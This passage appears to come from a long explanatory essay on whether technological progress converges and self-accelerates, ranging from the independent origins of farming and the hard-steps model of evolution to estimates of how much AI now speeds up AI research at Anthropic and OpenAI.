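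| Step | Old World | New World | How independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Southwest Asia, 10,000–9000 BCE; northern China, by 4500 BCE | Squash, about 8000 BCE; maize in Mexico, about 7000 BCE | No contact between hemispheres, but a shared change in climate |
| States | Susa (Iran), by 3500 BCE; Upper Egypt, 3500–3100 BCE; Erlitou (China), 1900–1500 BCE | Monte Albán (Mexico), 300–100 BCE; Virú (Peru), 200 BCE–200 CE | High between hemispheres, lower between neighbours |
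| Writing | Mesopotamia, about 3300 BCE; Egypt, about 3200 BCE; China, by 1250 BCE | Mexico, between 900 and 300 BCE | Mexico certainly, China probably, Egypt doubtful |
| Copper smelting | Southeast Europe and Iran, about 5000 BCE | Andes, by about 700 BCE; western Mexico, about 650 CE | Andes yes; Mexico probably learned from South America |

Farming is the strongest case. *Let's go fishing* counts at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently. New evidence can lower such counts. The Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov thought Ethiopians had domesticated wheat and barley separately, but Gillis and colleagues report that later work disproved this. Other crops, including coffee, do seem to have originated in Ethiopia.

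The regions were out of contact, but they all came out of the same ice age. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* notes that farming followed the stabilization of the climate in both hemispheres. A shared trigger would explain why long-time foragers began to farm within a few thousand years of each other. It also means that we can't infer from the eleven cases how often people would take up farming in a less favourable climate. The climate can't be the whole explanation, because there are no known farms from the previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago. People may not yet have accumulated the skills they needed.

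States arose less independently than a count of ten suggests. Uruk, in southern Iraq, grew rapidly after the Susa state collapsed, partly because people migrated from Susa. Hawai'i looks like the clearest case of independent development, but its settlers brought crops and a tradition of chiefs, so they repeated only the later steps toward a state. No more than a hundred people settled the islands around 800 CE, and within a thousand years their descendants had a state with hundreds of thousands of inhabitants.

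A society that devised its own script may still have got the idea of writing from elsewhere. In the early nineteenth century Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who couldn't read English, saw that settlers put speech on paper and worked out his own set of symbols for Cherokee syllables. He invented the system, but he already knew that writing was possible. Egyptians who traded with Mesopotamia could have been in a similar position, but nobody in Mexico could have heard of writing from abroad.

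The table gives much stronger evidence that societies arrived at the same steps than that they took them in the same order. In southwest Asia, people smelted copper well before they had states or writing. In Mexico, states and writing came centuries before smelting. The Incas ran an empire with bronze tools and kept records on knotted cords, but no one has shown that they had writing. Hawai'i had neither metal nor writing. Around the North American Great Lakes, people hammered natural copper into tools thousands of years before anyone there farmed. Farming came before states everywhere, presumably because officials need food that other people grow. Most of the rest of the order seems to have depended on local materials and needs.

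Separate societies differed more in the order of their developments than in their pace. The first state appeared about 6,000 years after the first domestic crops in southwest Asia and nearly 8,000 years after them in Mexico, although the two regions had different crops and Mexico had no oxen or horses.

### One scale for every society?

In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) tried to replace hand-picked examples with a systematic sample, using Seshat, a database of past societies. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three places in each: one where centralized societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. For each place, they recorded every society that had occupied it at 100-year intervals, from the beginnings of farming to as late as 1900, which gave them 414 societies.

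They coded each society on 51 variables and combined these into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, infrastructure, writing and money. Then they looked for the single score that would account for the most variation between societies. If the nine characteristics were unrelated, one score could account for only about 11% of the variation. The best score accounted for 77%, because the characteristics tended to occur together. A society with a large population, for example, usually also had officials, roads and written records.

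To check whether the pattern was limited to one part of the world, Turchin and colleagues left out each region in turn and predicted its societies from the others. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The typical result was 0.91 for North America, 0.74 for South America and 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The North American result is impressive because those societies developed without Eurasian influence for most of the period.

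The result has several weaknesses as evidence for convergence. The researchers chose characteristics that they already associated with complex societies, and three of the nine are measures of size. They also had no usable information for 3,700 of about 21,000 entries and had to estimate them statistically. The researchers behind another Seshat study, on religion, retracted it in 2021 after critics showed that its main finding depended on counting missing evidence as evidence of absence. The 2018 study didn't count missing evidence that way, and it reports similar results with other ways of handling the gaps.

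Many of the 414 societies were successors or neighbours of one another, so they do not amount to 414 independent trials. Later studies often share the same data too. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a survey of mathematical approaches to history, found eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which used Seshat. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) found that 271 societies from a revised version of Seshat fell into two distinct groups. Turchin and colleagues had also seen long periods of little change broken by sudden rises. Clustering at two levels is compatible with a general upward tendency, but also with a lower level that many societies rarely leave.

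More importantly, Seshat's score measures how people organize themselves, and is only weak evidence of whether their technology was improving itself. An empire could reach the top of the scale with excellent roads, a large bureaucracy and a library, and then not improve its ploughs for centuries.

### Two inventors at once

The other evidence for a fixed technology tree comes from within a single civilization. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium with electricity. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place and don't depend on any one inventor.

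The sociologist Robert Merton went further and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, so discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton thought that most of these would also have been made by others if someone had not published first. Once a result is public, other researchers who were close to it stop working on it, and nobody records that they would have succeeded.

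Estimates of how often people independently invent or discover the same thing vary widely. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writes that almost all significant new technologies were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found more than one serious attempt or workable description for 105 of them. For 72, or 38%, more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. But Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, puts the rate of independent discovery at only 2–3% for ordinary scientific papers, and far lower for patents. The estimates differ partly because important problems attract more people, and because famous inventions have better-documented histories, which makes rival inventors easier to find.

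Even a high rate of multiples doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples. Some apples will have several hands on them and others none. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this idea and found that chance alone could account for most of the recorded pattern. If people make each possible finding *m* times on average, and every finding is equally easy, the share that they make exactly *k* times is given by the Poisson formula:

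**share = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!**

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1.

| Average number of times (m) | Never made | Made once | Made more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

When m is 1, 26% of possible findings are multiples, and nobody makes another 37%. Historians can count only the 63% that someone made, and 42% of those are multiples. That share is close to the 38% for major inventions, so a world with that many multiples could have missed more than a third of the equally good inventions within its reach.

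The table also gives some support to convergence. If people keep searching, or more people join the search, m rises, and at an average of three the share of discoveries that everyone misses falls to 5%. For a civilization with thousands of years to spare, missing something the first time may not matter much, provided the search continues and each discovery remains possible to make.

Clancy reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. If an idea has a 2–3% chance each year of occurring to somebody else, probably nobody else will have published it after 20 years. At 10% a year, only 12% of ideas would still be undiscovered by then. He suggests that if human knowledge had to be rediscovered, the central ideas would be much the same but the more specific ones would differ.

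All these calculations treat inventors as separate trials, but inventors rely on the same earlier discoveries. Hall and Héroult had never heard of each other, but both knew the chemistry of aluminium and could produce a strong electric current by methods others had invented. Their success shows that the last step was easy once the earlier ones had been taken, but not how likely those earlier steps were. Suppose a discovery needs ten earlier discoveries, and each has an 80% chance of ever happening once the previous one has. The chance of all ten happening is about 11%, even if a hundred people would make the eleventh discovery the following year.

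Researchers who are cut off from each other tend to work on different problems. During the First World War, German and Allied scientists could no longer easily read each other's journals. One study that Clancy covers found that the share of citations going to the other side's work fell by 85%, and that the topics of the two sides' papers grew further apart every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. Around 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. In both cases the two sides had started from the same body of knowledge.

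### Why did industry begin only once?

Farming began in at least eleven places and states arose in perhaps ten, but sustained industrial growth began only in Britain. Other countries industrialized later and could learn from British machines, designs and engineers. Barnett and colleagues mention that Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but that smugglers took the designs abroad. The technology was evidently easy to copy. Economic historians disagree about why it appeared in Britain, so it is unclear whether it was also easy to originate.

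Robert Allen argues that Britain industrialized because its workers were expensive and its coal was cheap, which made it profitable to replace people with machines. He estimates that the spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning cotton, returned about 38% a year on its cost in England and 2.5% in France, and would have lost money in India. Engineers later improved such machines until they were profitable in places with lower wages too. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have since found that English hand-spinners, most of them women and children, earned much less than Allen assumed, which weakens his best example. If Allen is broadly right, industry should eventually start wherever labour is expensive and fuel is cheap, a combination that could easily occur on other worlds.

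Joel Mokyr gives more weight to beliefs. In his account, Europeans came to think that studying nature could improve ordinary life, and scholars and craftsmen began to exchange what they knew. Europe was politically divided, but its scholars formed a single community, so a thinker who offended one ruler could move to another's territory and still reach the same readers. *Spread of the cycles* traces this political division partly to geography, since natural barriers separate Europe's best farmland, while northern China has a single large productive core. Mokyr's conditions seem harder to meet than Allen's, because they require a particular culture as well as favourable prices.

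Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the lower Yangzi valley, China's richest region, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. England was then lucky that its coal was close to its workshops, while most of China's was far from the Yangzi, and that it could draw on land in the Americas. Pomeranz calculates that by 1830, replacing American cotton with English wool would have taken more than 20 million acres of pasture. Other historians think China fell behind much earlier. If Pomeranz is right, a civilization could have skilled workers, busy markets and good tools and still run out of land before it industrialized.

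Before the Industrial Revolution, China had come closest to industrializing. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), ironworkers smelted with coal, officials issued paper money, and inventors developed movable type and gunpowder weapons. By one well-known estimate, Chinese ironworks produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, roughly as much as all of Europe in 1700, although other scholars consider the evidence for this figure thin. Invaders took the north in 1127, and the Mongols completed their conquest in 1279. This growth didn't lead to an industrial economy under the Song or in the following centuries.

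The historian Jack Goldstone calls temporary periods of rapid progress "efflorescences" and includes the Dutch golden age of the seventeenth century among them. These periods suggest that rapid progress is fairly common but hard to sustain. Song China and Britain weren't independent cases, however. Paper and gunpowder had reached Europe from China long before 1700, so British inventors were building on Chinese work.

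### When the winner stops the race

British industry also ended everyone else's chance to industrialize independently. Within about a century, people almost everywhere had either imported the new machines or come under the power of those who had them. Statisticians call observations cut short like this censored. If a medical study ends while some patients are still alive, the researchers know only that those patients survived until then. Similarly, we know that the Yangzi valley hadn't industrialized by the time steamships arrived, but not whether it eventually would have on its own.

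Conquest interrupted development in the Americas even earlier. Eurasia took about 5,300 years to get from its first state to the factories of the 1760s. At the same pace, the Mexican societies that formed their first state between 300 and 100 BCE would have industrialized around the year 5100. The Spanish arrived about 3,500 years before that. The Aztecs' lack of factories is therefore no evidence against the tendency, though their cities are only weak evidence that factories would have followed.

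A single success is consistent with very different odds of industrializing. Suppose, for illustration, that five regions each had 5,000 years in which they could have industrialized, and that their chances were constant and independent. One success in those 25,000 total years gives a best estimate of 25,000 years for the average wait in a region left to itself, but the 95% confidence range runs from about 7,000 years to nearly a million. If the true average is near the low end, some region was bound to industrialize soon and Britain happened to be first, whereas if it is near the high end, Britain's industrialization was an extraordinary accident.

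The true range is wider still, because the assumptions are doubtful. The regions of Eurasia learned from one another, so there were fewer than five independent trials. If accumulated knowledge made industry more likely over time, the wait for a similar civilization would be shorter than constant odds imply. Observer selection, however, could make the true wait longer. Even a million-year wait would be brief compared with the history of life, about two hours on the one-year scale used earlier. But it would be some two hundred times as long as the time since the first cities, and a civilization would have to survive all of it.

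These societies also all belonged to the same species. Maize farmers and wheat farmers had inherited the same hands, capacity for language and long childhood in which to learn from adults. Comparing societies separated by an ocean shows what humans tend to do in different places, but not how often evolution produces a species capable of doing the same.

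## Does the long wait for a technological species count against the claim?

Earth had life for about four billion years before any species began to accumulate technology. That wait can't refute the claim, because "quickly" refers only to the time after a species starts doing so.

The wait matters for other reasons. It may mean that technological species are rare, in which case the claim may cover only a handful of civilizations. It is also evidence about how many routes evolution has to a technological species. If there is only one narrow route, other technological species probably resemble humans in whatever ways that route requires, and human history is a fairly good guide to them. If there are many routes, the claim has to hold for species that have much less in common with us.

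### What can we infer from being here?

Suppose there are a million habitable planets and a technological species evolves on one in 100,000 of them. Each of those ten species would find that its own planet had produced a technological species. If such species evolved on half the planets, each of the half a million species would find the same thing. Because of this observer selection, our own existence is a poor guide to how often technological species evolve.

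Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, calculate that our existence is evidence against a low chance of observers arising on each planet only if that chance is so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. With a million planets, that means a chance below about one in a million per planet.

Some philosophers prefer a different rule, the self-indication assumption, which makes a universe more probable in proportion to the number of observers in it. Under this rule, our existence would be strong evidence that we live in a universe where intelligence evolves easily. But the rule would also make a universe with a billion civilizations a hundred million times as probable as one with ten, before considering any astronomical evidence. Brewer and colleagues' method includes a correction that cancels this effect.

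Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, argues that our existence is good evidence that life begins easily. He uses the analogy of a person's conception. If half of all couples use contraception, a given person's parents probably didn't, because conception is much more likely without it. This inference works because both kinds of couple exist and most children come from couples who don't use contraception. The origin of life, however, is assumed to be either easy on all Earth-like planets or hard on all of them. Whitmire also considers a version in which conception is either easy for everybody or hard for everybody, but if enough couples tried, somebody would be around to ask the question in either case.

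### Carter's hard steps

The date when humans appeared might tell us more than the fact that we exist. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that we had appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, although the time evolution needs has no obvious connection with the time a star burns. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared earlier in Earth's history. If it usually took about as long as the Sun lasts, the match between two unrelated processes would be a coincidence. Carter preferred a third possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve. On most planets it would then never evolve before the star died, and on the few where it did, it would tend to appear late.

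Carter suggested that the path to intelligence includes hard steps, transitions so improbable that their expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but counts as a hard step if there is time for only a dozen.

The chance that one hard step has happened by time t grows in proportion to t. For n hard steps in a row, the chance that all of them have happened grows as **tⁿ**. With five steps, doubling the time available makes success 32 times as likely, so successes cluster toward the end. If a planet stays habitable for a time T, the average time left after the last step is

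**time left = T ÷ (n + 1)**

Earth's habitable period is about 5.5 billion years, and about a billion of those remain before the brightening Sun makes complex life impossible. The ratio of the two gives 5.5 as an estimate of n + 1, which suggests four or five hard steps. Carter originally estimated one or two, because scientists then expected Earth to stay habitable for another five billion years. These estimates are loose, since a single hard step would leave a billion years or less 18% of the time, and twelve would leave a billion years or more 9% of the time.

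The model also gives average dates for the earlier steps, which should divide the period evenly. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) list the five steps that other researchers have proposed most often. The table compares the model's dates for these steps with common estimates of the actual dates.

| Candidate step | Average date in a five-step model | Estimated date |
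|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.6 billion years ago | At least 3.7 billion years ago, perhaps 4.2 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion or earlier |
| Complex cells with a nucleus | 1.8 billion | 1.6–1.9 billion |
| Animals | 0.8 billion | About 0.6 billion |
| Humans | 0.1 billion years from now | Now |

This striking match is weaker evidence than it looks. Given that all five steps happened in time, the model spreads their dates randomly along the timeline, and each could easily fall a billion years from its average. The real steps were all at least half a billion years apart. Under the model, that would happen only about one time in ten, so the steps are more evenly spaced than we would expect from it. Researchers also chose these steps after seeing the history.

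The dates of the steps can't show how hard they were either. If each of five steps takes 50 billion years on average, about one planet in eight million completes all five within 5.5 billion years. If each takes 500 billion years, about one in 750 billion does. In both cases, the steps would happen at almost the same times on the planets that complete them.

This is why Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reach such a pessimistic result. They used the dates of four transitions (life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence) to estimate how long each one takes on average. They began by treating every order of magnitude as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to ten billion billion years. The dates are strong evidence against very short averages but not against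 very long ones, because observers will always find that their own ancestors completed the transitions in time. Before using the dates, they gave an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of completing all four transitions, and afterwards they gave 0.03%.

How pessimistic the result is depends on the longest average wait that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for each step. In a three-step version, they would have to cap that average at about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability that a planet's chance of producing a technological species is better than one in ten. They think such a cap would be unreasonably low, but no measurement excludes it. The dates are compatible with technological species being extraordinarily rare, but the argument that they are rare rests mostly on the starting assumptions.

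The hard-steps model makes a testable prediction. Small, dim stars called red dwarfs last roughly a hundred times as long as the Sun. With five hard steps, an equally suitable planet around one of them would be 100⁵, or ten billion, times as likely to produce intelligence. Since we orbit a different kind of star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that planets around red dwarfs must be at least 10,000 times less suitable. If astronomers find that many of these planets are suitable for complex life, that will be strong evidence against the model.

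### Did evolution wait for luck or for oxygen?

Mills and colleagues (2025) think there may have been no hard steps at all. The air had almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of the Earth's history, whereas Carter had assumed that the planet was always equally suitable for humans. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and the air has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years. Humans couldn't have lived here for the first 91% of the Earth's history, even if the evolutionary steps leading to them had happened quickly.

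If the period suitable for humans began 400 million years ago and ends in a billion years, we arrived less than a third of the way through it. Carter's formula then gives an n of 0.4, so our arrival date gives little reason to suppose there was even one hard step within that period.

Carter had already answered a version of this argument in 2007. He argued that living things put the oxygen in the air, so its late rise might itself be the result of a hard step. Mills and colleagues accept that an improbable rise in oxygen would bring the model back in another form. They argue that the rise was probably only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved, but they don't claim to have disproved Carter. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, which defends his model, mentions another possibility, a long series of innovations that each take time but lead predictably to the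 next.

Hanson raises a different objection in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that any particular step might have had to wait for the right conditions. But he thinks that without hard steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps between steps to be similar to each other and to the time the Earth has left. The dart comparison weakens the point about similar gaps, because random hard steps don't produce very regular gaps either. The point about the Earth's remaining time is stronger, though it rests on a single estimate, a billion years, which could be wrong by half.

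Telescopes may help settle the question. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets old enough to have developed it. If photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step, such air should be very rare.

### How much does life's early start show?

The origin of life is the step with the best evidence of being easy, because it happened so early. The oldest fossils used in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) are 3.7 billion years old. A recent genetic study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, only about 200 million years after the oceans formed.

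Observer selection weakens the obvious conclusion. If evolution usually needs about four billion years to get from microbes to people, then life had to start early on any planet where people exist to notice. Kipping allows for this by comparing two hypotheses, that life usually starts quickly on planets like Earth and that it usually takes longer than such planets last. For Earth's dates, the odds in favour of a quick start are at least

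**T ÷ (2 × delay before life)**

With T at 5.3 billion years and a delay of 0.2 billion, the odds are 13 to 1. The 2 in the formula is there because, if life and intelligence are both slow to arise, the Earth completed two hard steps, and the earlier of two random times is about twice as likely as a single random time to fall very near the start. The fossils alone give odds of only about 4 to 1.

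Kipping treats everything between the first life and intelligence as one slow step. If four hard steps followed the origin of life, life would tend to start earlier anyway, and the same reasoning would give odds of between 5 and 6 to 1. The odds also have to be combined with one's prior belief. Someone who initially gave a quick origin a 1% chance should raise that to about 12% given odds of 13 to 1.

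Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early date doesn't rule out life being very rare. Once the assumed origin of life is slow enough, making it a thousand times slower hardly changes how well it fits the date. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that an early start would rule out extreme rarity only if life began within about five million years of the Earth becoming habitable. Kipping adds that the genetic date may turn out to be wrong, and that Earth-like conditions may be rare. Even if microbes are everywhere, a later step could still be the hard one.

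### Traits that evolved many times, and one that didn't

We can also judge how hard a step is by counting how often it happened. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if we could replay the history of life, anything like human intelligence would be very unlikely to appear again. Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, disagreed because separate lineages so often evolve the same solutions. Image-forming eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times, and multicellular organisms more than 40 times.

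Some of these repeats are only partly independent. The philosopher Russell Powell has stressed that related animals may evolve the same trait because they inherited the same genes for building it. Flies and mice, for instance, use versions of the same gene to start eye development, though their eyes are very different.

Innovations that appear to have evolved only once can also seem less likely than they were. The paleontologist Geerat Vermeij found in 2006 that supposedly unique innovations are concentrated more than 540 million years ago, where evidence of other attempts is most likely to have been lost. Among recent innovations that had evolved repeatedly, half to three-quarters of the groups that had them contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out without trace. The first species to evolve an innovation may also prevent others from evolving it. According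 to *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, two kinds of microbe that live on light left too little opportunity for a third kind to evolve.

Neither explanation works well for technology. Human culture is recent, so its rivals can't have been lost over billions of years, and stone tools last a very long time. Humans may now be preventing other animals from developing technology, but they can't have stopped the dinosaurs from developing it. Vertebrates have lived on land for about 340 million years, for much of that time on separate continents, and nothing in the fossil record suggests that any of them accumulated technology before our own relatives did.

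The separate ingredients are much more common. Apes, dolphins, crows and octopuses all have large brains for their size. The last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was probably a tiny worm, so large brains probably evolved separately in the two groups. Crows and octopuses use tools, and even bumblebees learn from one another. Mills and colleagues infer that human intelligence may differ from that of other animals only in degree. But many of these species lack some other ingredient. Dolphins have no hands, and octopuses usually die at about the time their eggs hatch, so their young can't learn from them. Open-ended culture may need several traits together in one species, so it could be rare even though each trait is common.

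*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) notes that brains grew relative to bodies in certain mammal lineages over the past 60 million years, which some people see as a trend toward intelligence. But anyone who picks out lineages that now have large brains is bound to find that their brains grew. The paper also notes that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence.

The appearance of one technological species in 340 million years leaves the odds very uncertain. If the odds are constant over time, the best estimate of the average wait is 340 million years, with a 95% range from about 90 million to 13 billion. If the average were 90 million years, most planets with land animals would produce a technological species before their star became too hot. Only about one in ten would do so with an average of 13 billion years, assuming they had the 1.4 billion years that Earth's air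 may suit land animals. Observer selection makes it harder to dismiss even longer waits.

### Were Neanderthals a second trial?

Neanderthals are the closest we have to a second case. Their ancestors separated from ours at least half a million years ago, and they controlled fire, made glue from birch bark and fixed stone points to wooden shafts. But if our shared ancestors were already accumulating culture before the split, Neanderthals inherited it and don't count as a second origin. They would then be evidence only about what happens after culture starts to accumulate.

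Neanderthals lived for hundreds of thousands of years without farming or building cities, but *Homo sapiens* did neither before the end of the last ice age, nearly 30,000 years after the Neanderthals disappeared. Archaeologists still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction. If they did, they cut short a separate trial of technological development, as Europeans later did in the Americas.

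*Homo erectus* gives the claim less support. It survived in Asia until roughly 100,000 years ago, and its stone tools changed very little over more than a million and a half years.

### Fire, and animals that can't light one

A species with the abilities needed for advanced technology might still be unable to develop it because of its planet's air. In *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, Balbi and Frank (2023) argue that advanced technology depends on fire, and that fires in air like Earth's need about 18% oxygen. Today's air has 21%. In experiments with paper, nothing burned below about 16%. Animals need much less, and roughly 12% is probably enough for the smallest mammals. A planet could therefore have forests, animals and perhaps intelligence, but too little oxygen for fire. Balbi and Frank think Earth may have been like this for tens of millions of years around 200 million years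 ago, though Mills and colleagues describe oxygen as close to today's level ever since it rose.

Metal is hard to get without fire. Copper melts at 1,083 °C and iron at 1,535 °C, and people first reached such temperatures by burning wood and charcoal. Balbi and Frank consider other sources of heat, such as focused sunlight and hot rock, but fuel is easier to find, carry and control. Sea animals can't keep a wood fire burning under water, no matter how much oxygen there is, and the hottest springs on the sea floor reach only about 400 °C.

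This threatens the claim more directly than the four-billion-year wait does. Long-lived, sociable octopuses that taught their young and kept improving their techniques would meet the claim's starting condition, but might never make a furnace, an engine or a computer. Defenders could restrict the claim to species that can use fire. That would be fair, because an observer could check in advance whether a species can use fire, but it would shrink the basin by an unknown amount, since nobody knows how many intelligent species live in water. The octopuses might also reach self-improving technology without a furnace, by breeding other animals as tools or breeding themselves for intelligence.

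## Is AI now doing the work of improving AI?

Humans had fire, and their furnaces eventually led to computers. Some computer programs now help write and test their own successors. This lets us check the argument's fourth premise, that something a civilization has built comes to do what its inventors used to do.

Better technology once supported larger populations, and more people produced more inventions. This loop broke when richer parents began having fewer children. A country that wants more researchers today has to draw people away from other work and train them for years. If programs could do research, better technology would again supply more of the labour that improves technology.

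It could also supply that labour much faster than farming did. The chip industry came to need 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and took more than four decades to find them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compares this with the growth of AI developers' "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the programs that use it. Each year chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and programs need about a third as much computing for the same result. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the study rounds down to 10. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. Without the growth in spending, it would take about two years.

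### A parallel with genes and culture

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI could improve itself, and match each with a way humans became more capable. An AI's code and chip design correspond to genes, since they limit what it can learn from a given amount of data. Its reusable output corresponds to culture, and includes software tools, proofs, notes and answers that took a lot of computing to find but that other programs can now look up. Groups of AI agents could also specialize, as people do. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, whatever books he owned.

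DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi, improved entirely by the cultural route. It played against itself, searched ahead to find better moves than its first guesses, and trained on those moves to improve its first guesses. Its basic design stayed the same.

Human genes change so slowly that most gains in human ability since *Homo sapiens* appeared have come from culture and cooperation. AI developers can rewrite a program's code, the equivalent of its genes, in an afternoon and test the result within weeks. AI could therefore improve quickly through a kind of change that was almost unavailable to humans.

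If people repeatedly train AI models on the models' own unfiltered output, the models stop improving or get worse, much as a skill decays when learners copy it badly. To keep improving, they need a way to pick out the good output. AlphaZero can use the rules of Go for this, because every game ends in a win or a loss, but nobody has an equally quick test of whether a research idea is good. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible reasons self-improvement might stall.

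### Is AI research speeding up?

The most detailed evidence so far is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

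METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more at the start.

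The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7. The tests also cover well-specified tasks, where AI may improve fastest.

Outsiders also can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic had already been more cautious in public than in private. In the public version of an August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. This caution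 makes it less likely that Anthropic was exaggerating to impress investors, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

If progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026) gives a three-step argument for this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

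1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If each contributes half, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for AI causing only part of the speed-up.
2. Researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as time to think. If the two matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased by a factor of 4 to 9.
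3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the increase in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final guess is about 10.

A tenfold increase means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at a factor of about 12. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps give a factor of about 3.

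### How much of the work does AI do?

According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI doesn't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that, if the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But AI can double the pace of research without leading it, since a researcher can direct a project while AI writes nearly all the code.

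Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that an eightfold increase in code of equal quality would mean that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but some colleagues disagree. Progress on the capabilities index sped up far less than code output did, so writing code can't be the main thing holding research back. Part of the delay has moved to human review, which has become the slow step as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

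Controlled experiments would be more convincing, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) tried to compare programmers' speed with and without AI tools. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they may well have been the ones AI helped most. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't tell how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit.

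OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, describes a similar division of labour. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

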